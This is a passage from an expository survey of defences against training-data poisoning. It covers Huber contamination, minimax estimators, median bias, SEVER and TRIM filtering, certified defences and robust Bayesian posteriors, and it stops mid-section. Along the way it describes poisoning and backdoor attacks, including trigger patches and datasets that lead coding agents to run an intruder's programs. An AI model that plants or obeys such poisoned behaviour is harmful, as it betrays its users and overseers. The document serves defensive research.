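# Bayesian and robust-statistics defences against training-data poisoning by uncertain attackers

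## What data poisoning is and how statisticians describe contaminated data

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, altering or deleting training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. Research on it belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. It also overlaps with robust statistics, a much older field in which researchers since the 1960s have looked for ways to draw sound conclusions from samples that contain bad values. Early robust statisticians worried mostly about accidental errors, such as a misread instrument or a misplaced decimal point. A poisoner chooses the bad values deliberately, and the person training the model (the defender) usually doesn't know how many there are or what they are meant to achieve.

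### Adding, altering and deleting records

Adding data is the easiest of the three. Many systems constantly take in new reviews, feedback or insurance claims, so an attacker can often add data just by opening a user account, as Steinhardt, Koh and Liang observed in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). Changing a stored record means breaking into the system first. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same distinction for data scraped from the public internet.

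*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists three documented cases of poisoning. In each, the attackers fed new material to a system that kept retraining on whatever arrived. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted many near-copies of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies malicious software, to make the service misclassify that family.

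A poisoner who can alter records may change only the inputs, the labels, or both. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes small, bounded changes to a record from replacing it with anything the attacker likes.

Deletion gets the least attention, and Vassilev and colleagues' definition mentions only inserting and modifying data. Deletion still counts as poisoning, because removing inconvenient cases from a sample misleads as surely as adding false ones. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) built attacks only by deleting and duplicating true observations, so every value the defender sees is genuine.

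Inserting, deleting and altering records are not independent acts. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning* (2020) goes through the possible combinations but leaves out "insert and delete", because deleting records and inserting the same number is equivalent to altering them.

### Poisoning and test-time attacks

A test-time attack, also called evasion, changes the inputs to a finished model and leaves its training data alone. Two attacks on spam filters show how this differs from poisoning. Both add words common in legitimate mail to spam. In the poisoning attack, which Vassilev and colleagues trace to 2008, the attacker puts spam containing many of these words into the training set. The filter learns to treat the words as suspicious and starts blocking legitimate messages for everyone who uses it. In the test-time attack, the filter has been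 trained on clean mail, and the spammer adds one such word to each message before sending it. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) tried this on a standard filter in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and the average share of spam that got through rose from 19 to 50 percent. The rate of wrongly blocked mail did not change, because the attack affects only the messages the spammer alters.

### What poisoners want and what they know

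Researchers usually sort poisoning attacks into three types by the attacker's aim. In an availability attack, such as the spam-filter poisoning above, the attacker wants the model to perform badly in general. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants wrong answers on one or a few inputs and no change on the rest. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to respond to a hidden trigger. In an early demonstration from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels, and the trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen class. A backdoor attack requires some control over both the training data and the later inputs, so it is partly poisoning and partly evasion.

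Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the form of the model and the settings used to train it. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most query the model and see its answers. Any attacker in between is grey-box. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) considers a grey-box attacker who knows the data, the features and the model but not which defence is in place. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and takes it into account when choosing the poison.

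Researchers disagree about how much knowledge a defender should assume the attacker has. Steinhardt and colleagues assume full (white-box) knowledge, on the old security principle that a system should not depend on secrecy, and because a determined attacker can often work out the details anyway. Rios Insua and colleagues object that attackers almost never have perfect knowledge in practice, except perhaps insiders. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because white-box assumptions are useful for stress-testing a defence but poor for forecasting attacks. Which of these a defender needs depends on what the defence is supposed to deliver.

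### The defender's two unknowns

The defender does not know the amount of bad data, which may be zero. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences against backdoors, assumes that even a white-box defender, who has the model, the training procedure and all the data, cannot tell whether the data are poisoned. Honest mistakes also contaminate data, so the amount may be above zero even without an attacker.

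The other unknown is the attacker's intent. Rios Insua and colleagues list motives ranging from making money to damaging reputations to killing people. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned datasets that can lead coding agents to run an intruder's programs, while the activists in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* want to make the models useless. Intent affects how an attacker poisons the data. Someone planting a backdoor wants the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs so that people keep using it, whereas a saboteur has no reason to preserve its accuracy.

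### Two models of contaminated data

Statisticians mostly put intent aside and describe the amount. The standard description goes back to a 1964 paper by the statistician Peter Huber, reprinted as Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, which deals with estimating the centre of a normal distribution when some of the data come from elsewhere. In the general form of the Huber contamination model, the data are independent draws from the mixture

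(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the clean distribution that the defender wants to learn about, Q is any distribution whatever, and ε, the contamination fraction, is the share of the data that does not come from the clean source. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.05, each record has a 5 percent chance of coming from Q, so about 50 are bad. The adversary picks Q before anyone draws the sample and cannot react to what turns up in it.

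This mixture is a fair description of a poisoner who adds records, but not of one who deletes them. Because the mixture only adds to (1 − ε)P, every region of the data keeps at least a share 1 − ε of the probability that P gives it, whatever Q is. A poisoner who removes the largest 5 percent of the values leaves a region with no data, which no choice of Q at ε = 0.05 can reproduce. The omission can matter, because cutting the top 5 percent off a normal distribution lowers its mean by about 0.11 standard deviations, which is more than ten times the standard error in a sample of 10,000. The model doesn't cover alteration either, because altering a record removes a true one as well as adding a false one.

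The strong contamination model covers adding, altering and deleting records. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines a process that starts with n clean samples from a distribution in some known family. An adversary inspects the samples and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points, where ε is less than one half. The defender receives the result. Replacing a record is a way of altering it. Replacement also covers adding records, because 50 false records added to 950 true ones look the same as a sample of 1,000 in which the adversary has overwritten 50 at random. Deletion fits less exactly, because the adversary must fill each gap, but filling the gaps with copies of unremarkable records leaves the defender about as badly off as deletion would.

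Diakonikolas and Kane also describe a model of intermediate strength, in which the adversary replaces P with any distribution within ε of it in total variation distance. This means that no event's probability changes by more than ε. The adversary can add and remove probability but, as in Huber's model, never sees the sample.

Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that seeing the sample gives an adversary only a limited advantage. Any procedure that works against an adversary who must choose the corruption without seeing the sample can be adapted by collecting a larger sample and running the procedure on a random subset of it. The adapted procedure works nearly as well against an adversary who sees the whole sample and is allowed the same kinds of corruption. Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a dataset private gives little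 extra protection.

The theorem requires a larger sample, and its bound on that sample grows with the fourth power of the original sample size. The fourth power of 100 is 100 million, so the theorem is less useful to someone with a fixed dataset than to a theorist. Some increase is unavoidable. For example, estimating how many of m possible values a uniform source produces takes roughly √m samples when the adversary deletes data without seeing the sample, and roughly m when the adversary sees it first. Still, if data are plentiful, the choice between contamination models depends much more on what they allow the poisoner to do than on what the poisoner can see.

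### How a Bayesian learns and decides

A Bayesian analyst starts from a prior, π(θ), a probability distribution over the unknown quantity θ that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing any data. The likelihood, π(x | θ), is the probability of the data x for each possible value of θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, the probabilities the analyst assigns to values of θ after seeing the data:

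π(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ π(θ) × π(x₁ | θ) × … × π(xₙ | θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by a constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The analyst then writes down a utility u(a, θ), the value of taking action a when the truth is θ, and picks the action with the highest average utility under the posterior, called the Bayes action. If the action is to report an estimate and the penalty is the squared error, the Bayes action is to report the posterior mean.

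Bayesian inference is vulnerable to poisoning because of the likelihood, not Bayes' rule itself. The likelihood is an assumption about how the data were generated, and the usual one does not include an adversary. Carreau and colleagues use the term "oblivious Bayesian" for an analyst whose prior and likelihood both leave the adversary out.

### What one bad observation can do

Suppose an analyst has 100 observations from a normal distribution with an unknown mean θ and a known standard deviation of 1, and uses a flat prior, which favours no value of θ over another. The posterior for θ is then a normal distribution centred on the sample mean, with standard deviation 1/√100 = 0.1. If the sample mean is 0, the analyst reports an estimate of 0 and a 95 percent interval of about −0.2 to 0.2.

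Now a poisoner changes a single observation from 0 to 1,000. The sample mean and the posterior mean both rise by 1,000/100 = 10. The posterior standard deviation is still 0.1, because it depends only on the known standard deviation and the number of observations. The analyst is therefore as confident as before, but now reports an interval of about 9.8 to 10.2, centred a hundred posterior standard deviations from the original estimate. With a squared-error penalty, the analyst expects to lose 0.01 but will lose about 100.

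One bad observation can outweigh 99 good ones because the logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance from θ. Moving θ from 0 to 10 lowers the log-likelihood of the 99 good observations by a total of 4,950, but raises that of the bad one by 9,950, since it is now 990 away instead of 1,000. A more distant value would shift θ further, without limit. A prior worth one extra observation hardly helps, cutting the shift only from 10 to 9.9.

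An analyst who estimates the standard deviation from the data does get a warning. The one wild value raises the estimate from 1 to about 100, and the interval widens to roughly 20 on either side of 10. That interval includes the true mean but is too wide to be useful for almost any purpose, so the poisoner has still done general damage. A more careful poisoner can avoid triggering the warning by raising ten of the 100 observations by 3 each. This moves the mean by 0.3 but widens the interval only from about 0.2 to about 0.27 on either side, so it no longer includes the original estimate of 0.

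The same problem affects non-Bayesian methods and estimates other than means. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that a single outlier can move the ordinary sample average by any amount, and Steinhardt and colleagues note that one poisoned point can in some cases change a trained classifier arbitrarily.

### Four responses

Minimax methods assume an upper bound on the fraction of contaminated data and choose the procedure with the smallest worst-case loss within that bound. Robust Bayesian methods alter the likelihood, or replace it with another loss, so that an observation the model cannot explain has little influence. Other methods treat the number and identity of the bad records as unknowns and infer them from the data. Adversarial risk analysis assigns probabilities to the poisoner's aims and beliefs, uses them to forecast the attack, and picks the defence that performs best on average against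 that forecast.

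## Guarding against the worst corruption up to a set fraction

The minimax approach assumes nothing about the poisoner except a cap ε on the share of bad data.

### The case for planning against the worst

Poisoners hide what they want, so people who take this view seek a bound that holds for every corruption up to a fraction ε of the training data, including attacks nobody has thought of. Testing can't provide this assurance. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that the range of possible attacks is almost limitless, so a defence that stops every published attack may still fail against a new one. Testing against hypothetical attacks doesn't solve the problem, because the real attacker may think of a cleverer one.

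Secrecy is a poor substitute for a worst-case bound. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued against relying on it in 1883, when he wrote about military ciphers. If an attacker works out what a secret filter removes, the defender may never find out. By Blanc and Valiant's theorem, hiding the data also adds little protection when data are plentiful. From a worst-case standpoint, a forecast of the attacker's goals looks even weaker, since the attacker can change those goals or fake others once the forecast leaks.

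A defender can at least base a cap on the amount of poisoned data on facts about access. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, discuss a dataset on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, whose 59 contributors each supplied an average of 1.7 percent of the records. A defender who fears one rogue contributor can therefore justify a cap of about 2 percent without knowing whether that person is a malicious doctor or someone betting against a company's shares. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, note that researchers rarely consider rates above 20 percent, because attackers in settings like crowdsourcing can usually control only a small fraction of the participants. The cap may still be wrong, and most of the methods below require it as an input.

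### Huber's minimax problem

Huber's 1964 paper can be read as a game between a statistician, who picks the estimator, and an opponent, who picks the contamination. The clean data come from a normal distribution with unknown centre θ and standard deviation 1. The opponent supplies a share ε of the data from any distribution symmetric about θ. Symmetric contamination can increase the estimate's variance without biasing it, so the statistician looks for the estimator whose largest possible variance in large samples is smallest.

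The answer is a compromise between the mean and the median. It is the value of θ that minimises the sum of ρ(xᵢ − θ) over all observations, where

ρ(r) = r²/2 when |r| ≤ k

ρ(r) = k|r| − k²/2 when |r| > k

Statisticians now call ρ the Huber loss. Up to a distance k, an observation pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance, as it would on a mean. Beyond k the pull stays constant, however far away the observation lies. A very large k gives the mean, and a k close to zero gives the median. The best k depends on ε and solves

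2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. For ε = 0.1, k is about 1.14. With n observations, the variance of the estimate then never exceeds about 1.49/n, whatever symmetric contamination the opponent picks. The variance of the mean has no upper limit.

Apart from a constant, the Huber loss is the negative log-likelihood of a distribution that is normal in the middle and has exponential tails. This is the worst distribution the opponent can produce, so the minimax estimator is the maximum-likelihood estimator for the worst case. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) explain in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* that Huber used a similar idea to decide between two candidate distributions. The standard test multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the observations, so one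 extreme ratio can determine the outcome. Huber's test clips every ratio at upper and lower limits that depend on ε.

A poisoner has no reason to keep the contamination symmetric. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) drops the symmetry assumption and looks for estimators that keep both variance and bias low. Huber treated bias separately, and Loh's lectures, *Robust statistics* (2023), do the same. The median is the best estimator if only bias matters.

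### How far a poisoner can move the median

Suppose the clean data follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a poisoner supplies 10 percent of the records, all far to the right. Half of the data must lie below the median m. Only clean records lie there, and they make up 90 percent of the total, so

0.9Φ(m) = 0.5

This gives Φ(m) ≈ 0.556 and m ≈ 0.14. Moving the bad records further out doesn't change the median, but the mean rises by a tenth of their distance, which is 0.3 if they are at 3 and 100 if they are at 1,000.

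Under strong contamination, the poisoner can move the median further by overwriting clean records instead of adding to the sample. Replacing the lowest tenth of them with high values moves the median to the point m where Φ(m) = 0.6, or about 0.25.

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of bad data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of effectively zero, because one bad record can do this in a sample of any size. The median's is one half, the highest possible for a sensible estimate of a centre. The breakdown point shows when a method fails completely, but not how accurate it is before then. With 40 percent of the data bad, the median has not broken down, but one-sided poison can shift it by almost one standard deviation.

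This kind of resistance does not automatically carry over to regression, where the analyst predicts a response from several inputs (covariates). Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, recall the classical result that a single record whose input and response are both corrupted can have an unlimited effect on regression with the Huber loss. The loss limits the effect of a large prediction error, but the record's effect on a slope is that limited amount multiplied by the input, which the poisoner can make as large as they like. Pensia and colleagues fix this by filtering out records with suspicious inputs before fitting.

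### An error that more data cannot remove

The shift of 0.14 does not shrink as the sample grows. With a million records, the median's random error is only about 0.001, but the poisoner can still move the median by 0.14.

No other estimator has a smaller worst-case bias. Suppose the clean data could follow either N(−0.14, 1) or N(0.14, 1). When each curve is scaled to represent the 90 percent of the data that is clean, the part of either curve that lies above the other represents 10 percent of the data, which is the share the poisoner controls. In each case, the poisoner can add the part of the other curve that lies above the true one. Both cases then produce the same distribution of data, so the analyst can't tell them apart, however much data there is. Any estimate is therefore off by at least 0.14 in one of the two cases. Diakonikolas and Kane use this argument to show that an error of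 order ε is unavoidable even in Huber's model, where the poisoner only adds data. Halving ε to 0.05 roughly halves the minimum error, to 0.066.

A little poison does hardly any harm. Chen and colleagues proved that, when the loss is the squared total variation distance, the best worst-case risk is of the same order as the larger of ε² and the risk without contamination. For a simple mean the ordinary error is about 1/√n, so poison starts to matter when the number of bad records exceeds roughly √n, or about 100 in a sample of 10,000. At that level a one-sided poisoner can move the median by about 0.013, which is also the size of the median's random error.

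### Filtering data with many features

The median works well for one quantity, but a modern dataset may have thousands of features. Taking the median of each feature separately lets the errors accumulate. An error of 0.14 in each of 10,000 features puts the estimate a distance of 14 from the true mean. The statistician John Tukey proposed a version of the median that is based on the data viewed from every direction and keeps the error at order ε. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, however, which means that nobody expects to find a fast algorithm for it in general.

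Removing distant points does not solve the problem either. In 10,000 dimensions, a clean point from a standard normal distribution typically lies about 100 standard deviations from the centre, because small deviations in many features add up. A poisoner can place 1 percent of the data at that distance, all in one direction. None of these points is unusually far from the centre, but together they move the mean by one standard deviation.

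What gives them away is that they all lie in the same direction. Along that direction the clean data have a variance of 1, while the bad points contribute about 0.01 × 100² = 100. This is not a peculiarity of the example. If a share ε of the data moves the mean by δ in some direction, the bad points must on average lie δ/ε away from the true mean in that direction. The average of their squared distances is at least the square of their average distance, so they add at least

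ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance. The poisoner can reduce this signal only by settling for a smaller δ. Scattering the bad points in random directions also hides them, but then their effects on the mean mostly cancel out and the defender can afford to leave them in.

A filtering algorithm turns this into a procedure:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the data, and find the direction in which the data vary most.
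2. If the variance in that direction is about what clean data would produce, stop and report the mean.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction, and remove the most extreme points or reduce their weight.
4. Return to step 1 with the data that remain.

The filter cannot avoid removing some clean points. The basic version that Diakonikolas and Kane describe sets its cut-off so that fewer than a third of the points removed in any round are clean. A randomised version removes each point with a probability that rises with its squared distance along the suspect direction, and works under weaker assumptions about the tails of the clean data.

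The stopping rule in step 2 also limits the damage from any poison left in the data. If no direction has variance above 1 + λ, that poison can shift the mean by at most about √(ελ), plus an allowance for the tails of the clean data.

Because of that allowance, the standard filter falls slightly short of the best possible result. In clean normal data, a share ε of the points lies roughly √log(1/ε) standard deviations out or further. Poisoned points at that distance look like clean points in the tail, and a filter strict enough to catch them would remove too many good points. The final error is therefore of order ε√log(1/ε) instead of ε. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) closed the gap for means with few non-zero coordinates. Its algorithm, which takes ε as an input, filters along many directions at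 once, because a clean point is seldom extreme in many directions simultaneously.

Under strong contamination, the gap between what the data allow in principle and what fast algorithms achieve may be permanent. Diakonikolas and Kane cite a proof that no algorithm in a broad class can improve on ε√log(1/ε) in a reasonable time. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, list robust estimation among the problems where researchers have found such gaps.

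### SEVER: filtering gradients

Most defenders want to train a model rather than estimate a mean. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) connects the two tasks through gradients. A record's gradient describes how the loss on that record changes as the model's parameters change, and so which way training on that record would move them. Training stops when the average gradient is close to zero. Bad records can corrupt the result only if their gradients are large and point in a common direction, which is the same pattern that a filter for means detects.

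SEVER trains the model in the usual way on all the data. It then computes every record's gradient, subtracts the average, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. Each record's score is its gradient's squared distance from the average along that direction. The algorithm removes high-scoring records, retrains, and repeats.

SEVER's guarantee requires the gradients of the clean records to have variance at most σ² in every direction, at every setting of the parameters. Given enough data, SEVER finds parameters at which the true average gradient is at most of order σ√ε, apart from the base learner's error. If the loss is convex, and so has no false minima, the resulting model is close to the best available. Unlike the bounds for most simpler methods, this bound does not grow with the number of parameters.

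Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simplified version of SEVER that removes a set share of the records in each round. They based that share on the true ε, which a real defender would not know. On a spam-filtering task built from Enron emails, 1 percent poison raised SEVER's error from 3 percent to at most 7.3 percent. The competing defences had errors of 13.4 to 20.5 percent under the attacks that hurt them most. On a drug-design task with 10 percent poison, SEVER's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the others and 1.23 without poison. Several competing filters did worse than no defence because they removed mostly good records, which gave the poison more influence.

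At 3 percent poison on the spam task, SEVER's error rose to 13.5 percent under the worst attack. Some bad records had no gradient at first, because the model already classified them correctly, and they became harmful only after the filter had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error on the six troublesome attacks to 7.4 percent or less, but a defender who did not know about those attacks would have had no reason to run it. The theoretical version of SEVER avoids this problem by filtering until the variance falls below a threshold, but that threshold depends on σ, which the defender has to supply.

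### TRIM: fitting the most consistent records

TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues designed for linear regression, uses prediction errors instead of gradients. The defender specifies the number of clean records, n. TRIM fits a model to n records chosen at random, keeps the n records in the whole dataset that this model predicts best, refits the model to them, and repeats until the loss stops falling. Poisoned records can remain only if they lie close to the fitted line, where they should do little harm.

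The accompanying theorem makes no assumption about how the clean data are distributed. Let α be the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones. For ordinary least squares there is a subset containing at least a share 1 − α of the clean records on which the mean squared error is at most

1 + α/(1 − α)

times the error of a model trained on clean data alone. With 20 poisoned records for every 100 clean ones, the factor is 1.25. However, the theorem applies to the best possible choice of model and subset, and TRIM may settle on one that is only locally best. Nothing in it protects the clean records outside the subset, either.

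In experiments, TRIM did much better than the theorem guarantees. Jagielski and colleagues poisoned data on warfarin doses, loans and house prices at rates from 4 to 20 percent, and TRIM's error was at most 1 percent higher than that of a model trained on unpoisoned data, and sometimes lower. Regression with the Huber loss did badly, in one case increasing the error to 3.28 times that of an undefended model.

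Müller and colleagues found almost the opposite for Huber regression on the warfarin data. Poisoning 2 percent of the data raised the typical model's average error by 29 percent, but Huber regression's by only 1 percent. The attacks explain much of the difference between the two studies. Müller and colleagues kept realistic inputs and changed only the response, and the Huber loss is designed to give extreme responses less weight. Jagielski and colleagues let the attacker choose the inputs as well, which exploits the weakness that Pensia and colleagues describe. A robust loss may therefore be enough when the attacker can change only the response, but not when the attacker can also choose the inputs.

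### The certified defences of 2017

The methods so far come with theorems about broad classes of data, but Steinhardt and colleagues wanted a numerical guarantee for a particular dataset and filter. They studied defenders who remove outliers and then train a classifier with a convex loss on the rest. Their sphere filter removes records too far from the centre of their class. Their slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the centres of the two classes.

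Their bound rests on a short argument. The loss on the clean records cannot exceed the loss on the clean and poisoned records together, because no record has a negative loss. Training minimises the combined loss, so the result is no higher than it would be for any other model θ. And for any given θ, each poisoned record adds at most the largest loss that a record can have and still pass the filter. The worst-case loss is therefore no greater than

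(average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any record that passes the filter)

whichever θ the analyst plugs in. An algorithm searches for the θ that makes this sum smallest. It also produces a candidate attack, so the analyst can see how much of the bound a real poisoner could achieve. In this work ε is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones. The certificate is approximate, because it assumes that training loss is close to test loss and that the filter does not remove clean records that matter.

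The results depended heavily on the dataset. On MNIST-1-7, a set of images of handwritten ones and sevens, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the error above 4 percent, even with 30 poisoned records for every 100 clean ones. The certified limit was 7 percent. On IMDB, a set of reviews to be classified as positive or negative, just 3 poisoned records per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12 to 23 percent. The digit images form two well-separated groups, so a record that passes the filter cannot be very misleading. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to the classification, and the two classes lie close together, so poisoned records can pass the filter and still be very misleading.

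These figures are for a filter that knows the true centre of each class. A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated them this way, the digit images remained safe with up to 5 poisoned records per 100 clean ones, but with 30 the error reached 40 percent. The poison had shifted the estimated centres, which also shifted the filter's boundaries.

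Steinhardt and colleagues presented their certificates as a way to compare defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system, because the calculation needs a clean copy of the data. It also needs a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. The SEVER paper, which Steinhardt co-wrote, calls the 2017 outlier detector brittle in high dimensions and gives this as a reason for developing a better one. It also reports that Steinhardt and colleagues later found ways around several common outlier detectors, and it uses their stronger attacks to test SEVER. SEVER keeps the goal of a worst-case guarantee but filters by variance instead of distance from a centre.

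### What the guarantees assume and what they cost

Every guarantee for a mean depends on assumptions about the clean data, and weaker assumptions give larger errors. Diakonikolas and Kane give the best achievable rates for data whose variance is at most 1 in every direction. The last column shows their values at 1 percent contamination, ignoring constant factors.

| Assumption about the clean data | Order of the unavoidable error | At ε = 0.01 |
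|---|---|---|
| Normal | ε | 0.01 |
| Tails no heavier than a normal distribution's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Bounded fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 |
| Bounded variance only | √ε | 0.10 |

An example explains the last row. Suppose 99 percent of an insurer's customers claim nothing and 1 percent claim 10 units each. If all the claims are genuine, the true mean is 0.1. If the 1 percent are fraudulent, the true mean is 0. The data are the same in both cases, and the variance of the genuine claims is at most about 1, so an analyst who assumes only bounded variance cannot rule out either. An analyst who assumed normal data would reject the large claims, which would be a mistake if they were genuine. The accuracy in the first row depends on knowledge about honest data that many defenders do not have.

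Robust methods can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. On clean normal data, the Huber estimator tuned for ε = 0.1 has a variance about 8 percent higher than the mean's, so it needs 108 records to match the precision the mean gets from 100. The median needs 157. This is a small loss of precision in exchange for protection against unlimited error, at least for symmetric data. With skewed data, a robust method can also be wrong on average. If insurance claims follow an exponential distribution, in which small claims are common and large ones rare, discarding the largest 5 percent lowers the average by 16 percent, even if every claim is honest.

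Müller and colleagues argue that a defence should not damage an unpoisoned dataset, because the true ε may be zero. A filter that stops when the variance looks normal largely meets this requirement, since it removes few or no records from well-behaved clean data. TRIM and the simplified SEVER, by contrast, discard a set share of the records whatever the data look like. However, Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that real data often vary much more in a few directions than in the rest, and a variance filter may treat this natural variation as poison.

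Removing records from clean data sometimes helps. TRIM's error on the house prices was up to 6.4 percent lower than that of a model trained without poison or defence. On the drug data, all the filters improved on the clean result when ε was small, apparently because they removed a few natural outliers. The minimax criterion ranks procedures only by their worst case, so it does not reflect such gains or ordinary losses on clean data. Maleki and colleagues observe that many methods are optimal by the traditional minimax standard, and ask whether a refined version could distinguish between them.

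The average error can also hide who is harmed. Among clean records, a defence is most likely to discard those that the rest of the data predict badly. In a dosing model, these may come from patients who really do need an unusually high or low dose. A model trained without them can have a good average error and still give those patients the wrong dose.

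## Discounting observations that the model cannot explain

Filters such as TRIM and SEVER keep or drop each record and then return a single fitted model. A robust Bayesian analyst keeps every record but gives it less weight the worse it fits the model. This produces a full posterior, so decisions can account for the remaining uncertainty about θ. The analyst doesn't need to model the attacker, because a record's weight depends on its value, not on who supplied it or why. Most of these methods also work without an assumed upper limit on the share of bad data, although each has a setting that controls how quickly a record loses weight as its fit worsens.

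The discount is easiest to see in an observation's score, the slope of its log-likelihood at θ, which measures how strongly the observation pulls on θ. For normal data with a standard deviation of 1, an observation at distance r from θ pulls with strength r, which is why changing one of 100 observations from 0 to 1,000 in the earlier example moved the posterior mean by 10.

### Heavy-tailed likelihoods

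The oldest remedy is to assume from the start that wild values sometimes occur. A common choice is the Student-t distribution, whose density at distance r from the centre is proportional to

(1 + r²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

The degrees of freedom, ν, set how heavy the tails are, and a very large ν gives back the normal distribution. The pull of an observation is now

(ν + 1)r / (ν + r²)

With ν = 4, the pull peaks at 1.25 for an observation 2 units out and then declines. An observation 1,000 units out has a pull of only 0.005, and in the example it moves the posterior by less than 0.001. A normal likelihood makes a value of 1,000 so improbable that a shift in θ is the more plausible explanation, whereas under a Student-t likelihood it is more plausible that the value is a rare draw.

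The Student-t likelihood also arises if each observation is normal with its own unknown variance, which the analyst infers along with θ. An observation far from the rest gets a large variance and so a small weight. *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) analyses a related scheme that raises each observation's likelihood to its own unknown power. If the powers have a gamma prior, averaging over them gives a normal likelihood tails like those of a Cauchy distribution, which is a Student-t with one degree of freedom.

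These methods use ordinary Bayesian inference with a different assumption about the data. The drawback is that the assumption also applies to the honest data, so a fitted Student-t model predicts that outliers will keep appearing, even if all the outliers in the training set came from a poisoner.

### Generalised posteriors and the density-power divergence

The alternative is to keep the normal model for honest data and change how the analyst learns from it. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, argue that a prior can be updated through any loss ℓ(θ, x) that connects the parameter to the data:

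π(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ π(θ) × exp{−β[ℓ(θ, x₁) + … + ℓ(θ, xₙ)]}

This is a generalised posterior, in which β, called the temperature or learning rate, sets how much weight the data get relative to the prior. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and β = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. Because the losses add up, the analyst reaches the same posterior whether the data arrive one at a time or all at once. Bissiri and colleagues present the formula as the Bayesian counterpart of Huber's estimators, which minimise the same total loss but return only one value of θ.

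A popular robust choice comes from the density-power divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. For a model with density f(x | θ) and a power γ > 0, the loss is

ℓ(θ, x) = −f(x | θ)^γ / γ + (1/(1 + γ)) ∫ f(y | θ)^(1+γ) dy

The first term lowers the loss for values of θ that make x probable. The second stops the model from lowering the loss simply by concentrating its density on a few points, and it is constant for a normal model with known variance. As γ approaches zero, losses of this kind converge to the negative log-likelihood, as *On Default Priors for Robust Bayesian Estimation with Divergences* explains.

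Differentiating the loss shows where the robustness comes from. The pull of an observation is its ordinary pull multiplied by f(x | θ)^γ, the model's own density at that point raised to the power γ. For a normal model with variance 1 and an observation z standard deviations from the centre, this weight is, apart from a constant,

exp(−γz²/2)

At γ = 0.5, the weight is about 0.78 at 1 standard deviation, 0.37 at 2, 0.11 at 3 and 0.0001 at 6, so distant points have almost no influence. A point's influence, z times its weight, peaks at 0.86 about 1.4 standard deviations out.

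Researchers disagree about whether the result still expresses beliefs. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove that a generalised posterior matches an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that does not involve θ. The density-power loss for a normal mean fails this test. It levels off as x moves away from θ, so exp(−βℓ) approaches a positive constant instead of zero, and no rescaling can turn it into a probability density over the whole line. McAlinn and Takanashi call the result a "decision posterior". Its weights best balance fitting the data against staying close to π(θ), but they are not the analyst's probabilities for θ. Bissiri and colleagues regard the weights as beliefs, and think that an analyst can hold beliefs about a parameter without a full model of the data. The disagreement does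 not change the numbers, but it matters to a defender who wants to multiply them by utilities and call the answer an expected utility, since on McAlinn and Takanashi's account that calculation needs a separate justification.

Marusic and colleagues point out that when the loss is bounded, the posterior has a finite total only if the prior does. The flat prior in the earlier example would therefore not work with the density-power loss, because that loss levels off.

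### Posteriors built from Huber-type losses

The analyst can also put the Huber loss ρ into the exponent:

π(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ π(θ) × exp{−[ρ(x₁ − θ) + … + ρ(xₙ − θ)]}

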